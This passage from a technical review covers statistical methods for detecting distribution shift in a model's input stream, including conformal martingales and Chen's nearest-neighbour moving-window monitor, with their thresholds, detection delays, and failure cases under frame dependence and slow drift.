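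Earlier versions of this method reacted slowly to late shifts because the fee kept reducing their wealth before the shift. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times, so some of it remains when the shift arrives. In one experiment, 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs preceded severely corrupted ones. With 1,000 calibration images, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

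Detection is somewhat faster when a method controls the average run length (the mean number of inputs before a false alarm) instead of the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With that probability limited to 1%, the weighted martingales of Prinster and colleagues took an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs to detect a harmful change on three tabular datasets. A version with an average run length of at least 20,000 took 102, 156 and 143.

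These guarantees all assume that the ordinary scores are independent or exchangeable, except that the weighted version allows for a specified shift. Kuang and Xia's formula, for example, accounts for the dependence created by a shared calibration set, but not for dependence between inputs from the same scene.

### Nearest neighbours in a moving window

*Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (Chen, 2016) adapts the two-sample nearest-neighbour test to monitor a stream. The recommended version keeps only the most recent inputs, such as the last 200, and finds each one's nearest neighbours among them. It then splits this window at every time except a few near the ends, and computes a $z$ value for each split by testing the older part against the newer part. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest $z$ value exceeds a threshold.

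Because the monitor examines so many splits, the threshold is much higher than the usual 1.645 for a single one-sided test. Chen derived a formula for the threshold that uses only the frequencies of certain neighbour patterns, such as mutual and shared neighbours, which the operator can estimate from past data. For one neighbour in ten dimensions and an average run length of 10,000, the formula gives 4.07, and the required threshold is 4.04. For three neighbours in 1,000 dimensions, a simpler formula based on the normal approximation gives 4.33, but the corrected formula matches the simulated value of 3.71.

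Chen ran simulations with a 1% chance of stopping too early and counted how often the test detected a change in the mean within 100 inputs. With normal data in 100 dimensions, the five-neighbour version detected the change in 81% of runs, compared with 63% for a test based on Hotelling's T². With normal data in ten dimensions, Hotelling's test was far better, at 69% compared with 15%. With skewed data in ten dimensions, the nearest-neighbour test detected the change in 95% of runs and Hotelling's test in 34%.

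The run-length formula assumes that inputs are independent over time. Suppose a window of 200 frames consists of 100 pairs of nearly identical successive frames. A split in the middle separates no pair, so every frame has its nearest neighbour on its own side, and $z$ is about 10. This is far above the alarm threshold of 4.04, so the monitor raises an alarm as soon as it starts. Chen suggests the approach can remain useful under weak dependence, but does not extend the formula to that case. The later block permutation method applies to a complete recorded sequence.

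A moving window tolerates slow drift, because the older part of the window drifts too. If the mean moves steadily by two standard deviations over 20,000 inputs, it moves by only 0.02 standard deviations within a window of 200. The monitor will probably miss this change, even if the model has stopped working by the end of the 20,000 inputs.

The operator of the road camera also has to convert the average run length from frames to time. At 30 frames a second, an average run length of 10,000 frames is less than six minutes. Keeping one frame a minute extends it to about a week and removes most of the dependence between frames. But a window of 200 frames then covers more than three hours, long enough to include both daylight and darkness, so the monitor may raise an alarm every evening.
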